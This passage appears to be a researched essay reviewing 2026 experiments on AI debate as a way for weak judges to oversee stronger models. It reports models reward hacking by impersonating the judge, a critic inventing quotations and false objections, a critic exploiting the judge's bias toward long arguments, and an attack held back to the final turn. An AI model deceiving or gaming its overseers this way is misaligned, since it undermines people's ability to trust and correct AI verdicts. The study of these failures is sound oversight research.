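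The same judge also did less of its own checking when it heard from a critic. It checked for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in 31% of its correct verdicts in debates. Another AI model estimated these rates from the transcripts and no person has verified them, so small differences mean little. This difference is large enough to suggest that a second expert can make a weak judge check less.

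Even the successful judges may have relied on the critic more than their checking suggests. In a later version of their post, Elasky and colleagues say that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (a measure of how many cases it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap is probably because critics make mistakes on harder questions, which are also harder for the judge. But the high checking rates in the table cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how carefully the judge checks when the critic misleads it.

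Judges who accept a more knowledgeable critic's view without checking it will still reach better verdicts. But this is deference, and it works only as long as the critic is both better informed and honest.

Critics sometimes invent faults. In one case, a critic traced a correct program by hand but missed a step that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong output. The critic repeated the faulty trace even after the proposer pointed out the missing step. Critics objected to a right answer in 3.0–10.7% of the debates about code, but only 0.8–1.7% of those about logic puzzles. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that a false objection is harder to make plausible in a logic puzzle, where the judge can compare it with several worked examples. A false account of what a program does can easily fool a judge who isn't running the program.

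### What the judge gained from hearing both sides

These judges benefited from a good objection, but they learned almost nothing from seeing who answered whom, so dialectical superiority hardly mattered. When the researchers removed every speech after the critic's first one, the verdicts in the three successful pairings stayed the same 94–99% of the time.

The researchers later added mathematics problems, and by their count debate then helped in five of eight pairings. In one of those five, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after hearing the proposer defend its answer alone, but it scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer. The proposer's speeches had lowered the model's score, and adding the critic only reversed that loss.

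A researcher objected in a comment on the post that the method sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and both could win. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. Their results are therefore good evidence about a second opinion from someone trying to help, but much weaker evidence about a critic who gains only when the proposer loses.

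### Training a model to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model under that incentive. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, the same model with different instructions, criticised her solution. A smaller model, which was not updated during training, judged whether her answer was right. It voted eight times on each debate, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

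Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% when she trained with Bob and the judge, 72.6% when she trained with the same judge but without Bob, and 77.3% when she trained on the true answers. Bob therefore closed about 45% of the gap between learning from the judge's opinions and learning from the truth.

Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising after her accuracy peaked and began to fall, a pattern researchers call reward hacking. She had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and did so in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop these tricks, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. On questions whose answers nobody knows, the designers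 can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't just stop training in time.

The model may have taken longer to learn to cheat partly because it was learning more slowly overall. To keep the game stable, the researchers reduced its learning speed to a quarter in debate training and spent only half of each batch on Alice's solutions. Slower learning wouldn't obviously explain why the model's accuracy peaked higher.

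The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but with further training she ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win.

### The critic who wins too easily

Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. He often pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In some runs, the researchers told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because he was rewarded only when the judge voted against Alice.

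In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward long arguments. According to the team's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy collapsed in these trials. This makes sense, since Alice has nothing to gain from being right if Bob wins whatever she writes.

Limiting each critique to 50 to 150 words solved the problem, but risked leaving Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think debate training probably produces judge-hacking by default unless designers restrict the players. This is close to Goldman's fear. The better debater won because the judge liked long arguments, and the game was useful only after the designers noticed this and stopped him from writing them.

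The judge's ability also mattered. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it voted and limited its response to under fifty words, Bob began to bluff. He made up quotations, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy a lot, to nearly what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. The reply had added nothing with the stronger judge, and rebuttals had added little in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Hearing both sides may therefore matter most when one side bluffs and the judge can't tell, although Alice also used many capital letters in her replies.

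A further experiment separated knowing the truth from convincing a judge of it. When the researchers rewarded Bob for saying correctly whether Alice was right, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. He was then like a toxicologist who is right about PCBs but can't convince the jury. The researchers suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

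### A good answer or a good verdict

DeepMind's post compares Bob to a defence attorney, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Bob may even lie. After training, the designers will use only Alice's first answers, so it matters little to them whether any particular verdict is fair.

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic on easier mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In one version, the critic began by saying that the answer looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

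The proposer could still improve, because right answers only have to win more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge approves 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. A right answer is then five times as likely to earn the reward, so training still pushes the proposer towards the truth. But Goldman's novice needs the verdict itself to be correct, as a juror does, and this judge rejects 90% of right answers.

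Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) asked whether the critic needs to improve at all. They had a model write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then picked the ones that did best with the judge, instead of training the model. On ten programming problems, the solutions the judge liked best were wrong more often than a typical solution. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference to accuracy.

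They tested only 28 questions in their main experiments, at about $500 each, and say they can't rule out a small benefit from a better critic. Their finding conflicts with early trials at DeepMind, where training Alice against a critic that never changed did no better than training her without one. One possible reason is that a long training run gives Alice time to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, while picking the best of 20 solutions gives her little chance to do so. If so, self-play is needed, as Irving and colleagues assumed, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

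### When one side is stronger

All of these 2026 experiments set copies of one model against each other, so they show what happens between debaters of equal ability. The two sides still had unequal chances, because Bob could read Alice's solution and tailor his attack to it, while Alice had to write a solution that would survive any attack he might think of.

The debaters can also be much stronger than the judge. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose results *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises, measured this gap with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead means a player can expect to score about 91% against the opponent. They compared debate with three other games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. At the same rating gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the overseen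 system grew stronger. This is a warning for people who want to judge systems far more capable than themselves, but it doesn't settle what happens when one expert is much stronger than the other.

Jiang and colleagues come closer to Goldman's case because their two experts were different models that actually disagreed. They collected 620 disputes over difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and other graduate-level subjects. Exactly one expert was right in each dispute. Weak AI judges then decided the answer under several arrangements.

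| What the judge went by | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 19.6% |
| A debate in which neither expert could change its answer | 49.2% |
| A separate case from each expert, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the experts tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

On average, the debates did no better than Brewer's coin toss, and worse than letting the experts make their cases separately. Hearing the experts attack each other seems to have made it harder for these judges to tell who was right.

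In the discussions, each expert looked for the crux, the premise or step they disagreed about, and could switch to the other's answer. They ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and the judge then almost always accepted their shared answer. So the judge had very little effect on the result, and the experts sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

A novice who knew the experts' track records could have done slightly better. In every set of questions, one of the two experts was clearly stronger, and it was right in 64.6% of the disputes on average. Always siding with that expert would have beaten every arrangement in the table, but the novice would have needed to know beforehand which expert was stronger.

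The comparison is also somewhat unfair to debate, because these debaters had to stick to their first answer even if the other side had convinced them. And the discussion works only if the experts are broadly honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume. A toxicologist paid by a chemical company has no reason to concede the crux. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with one pair of experts, debate did about three points better than discussion. This fits the results of Elasky and colleagues, since in both cases debate between experts helped only judges who could check what the experts said.

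### A bad argument for a right answer

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, from reading tests to programming problems, so it is still unknown whether the results carry over to questions with no agreed answer.

Even an answer key can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues automatically reviewed a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks and flagged 646 as flawed. One task's test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no computer allows, so every correct program failed. A critic could truthfully say that a good program would fail the test, and a judge who approved the program would be blamed.

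Elasky and colleagues found a different difficulty in mathematics, where models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. This happened even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. A critic who exposes one of these steps has found a real mistake, but the answer is still right. In Pollock's terms, the critic has undercut the argument without rebutting its conclusion.

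Checking one small step may therefore settle little. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that spotting a flaw in Alice's reasoning may not help a judge who has to rule on the final answer, because the judge must then work out the answer for itself. Similarly, a juror who learns that a mouse study was badly run still has to decide whether PCBs caused the electrician's cancer. Elasky and colleagues would like to try mathematics problems with marks for each step, so that finding a bad step would settle at least part of what the judge has to decide.
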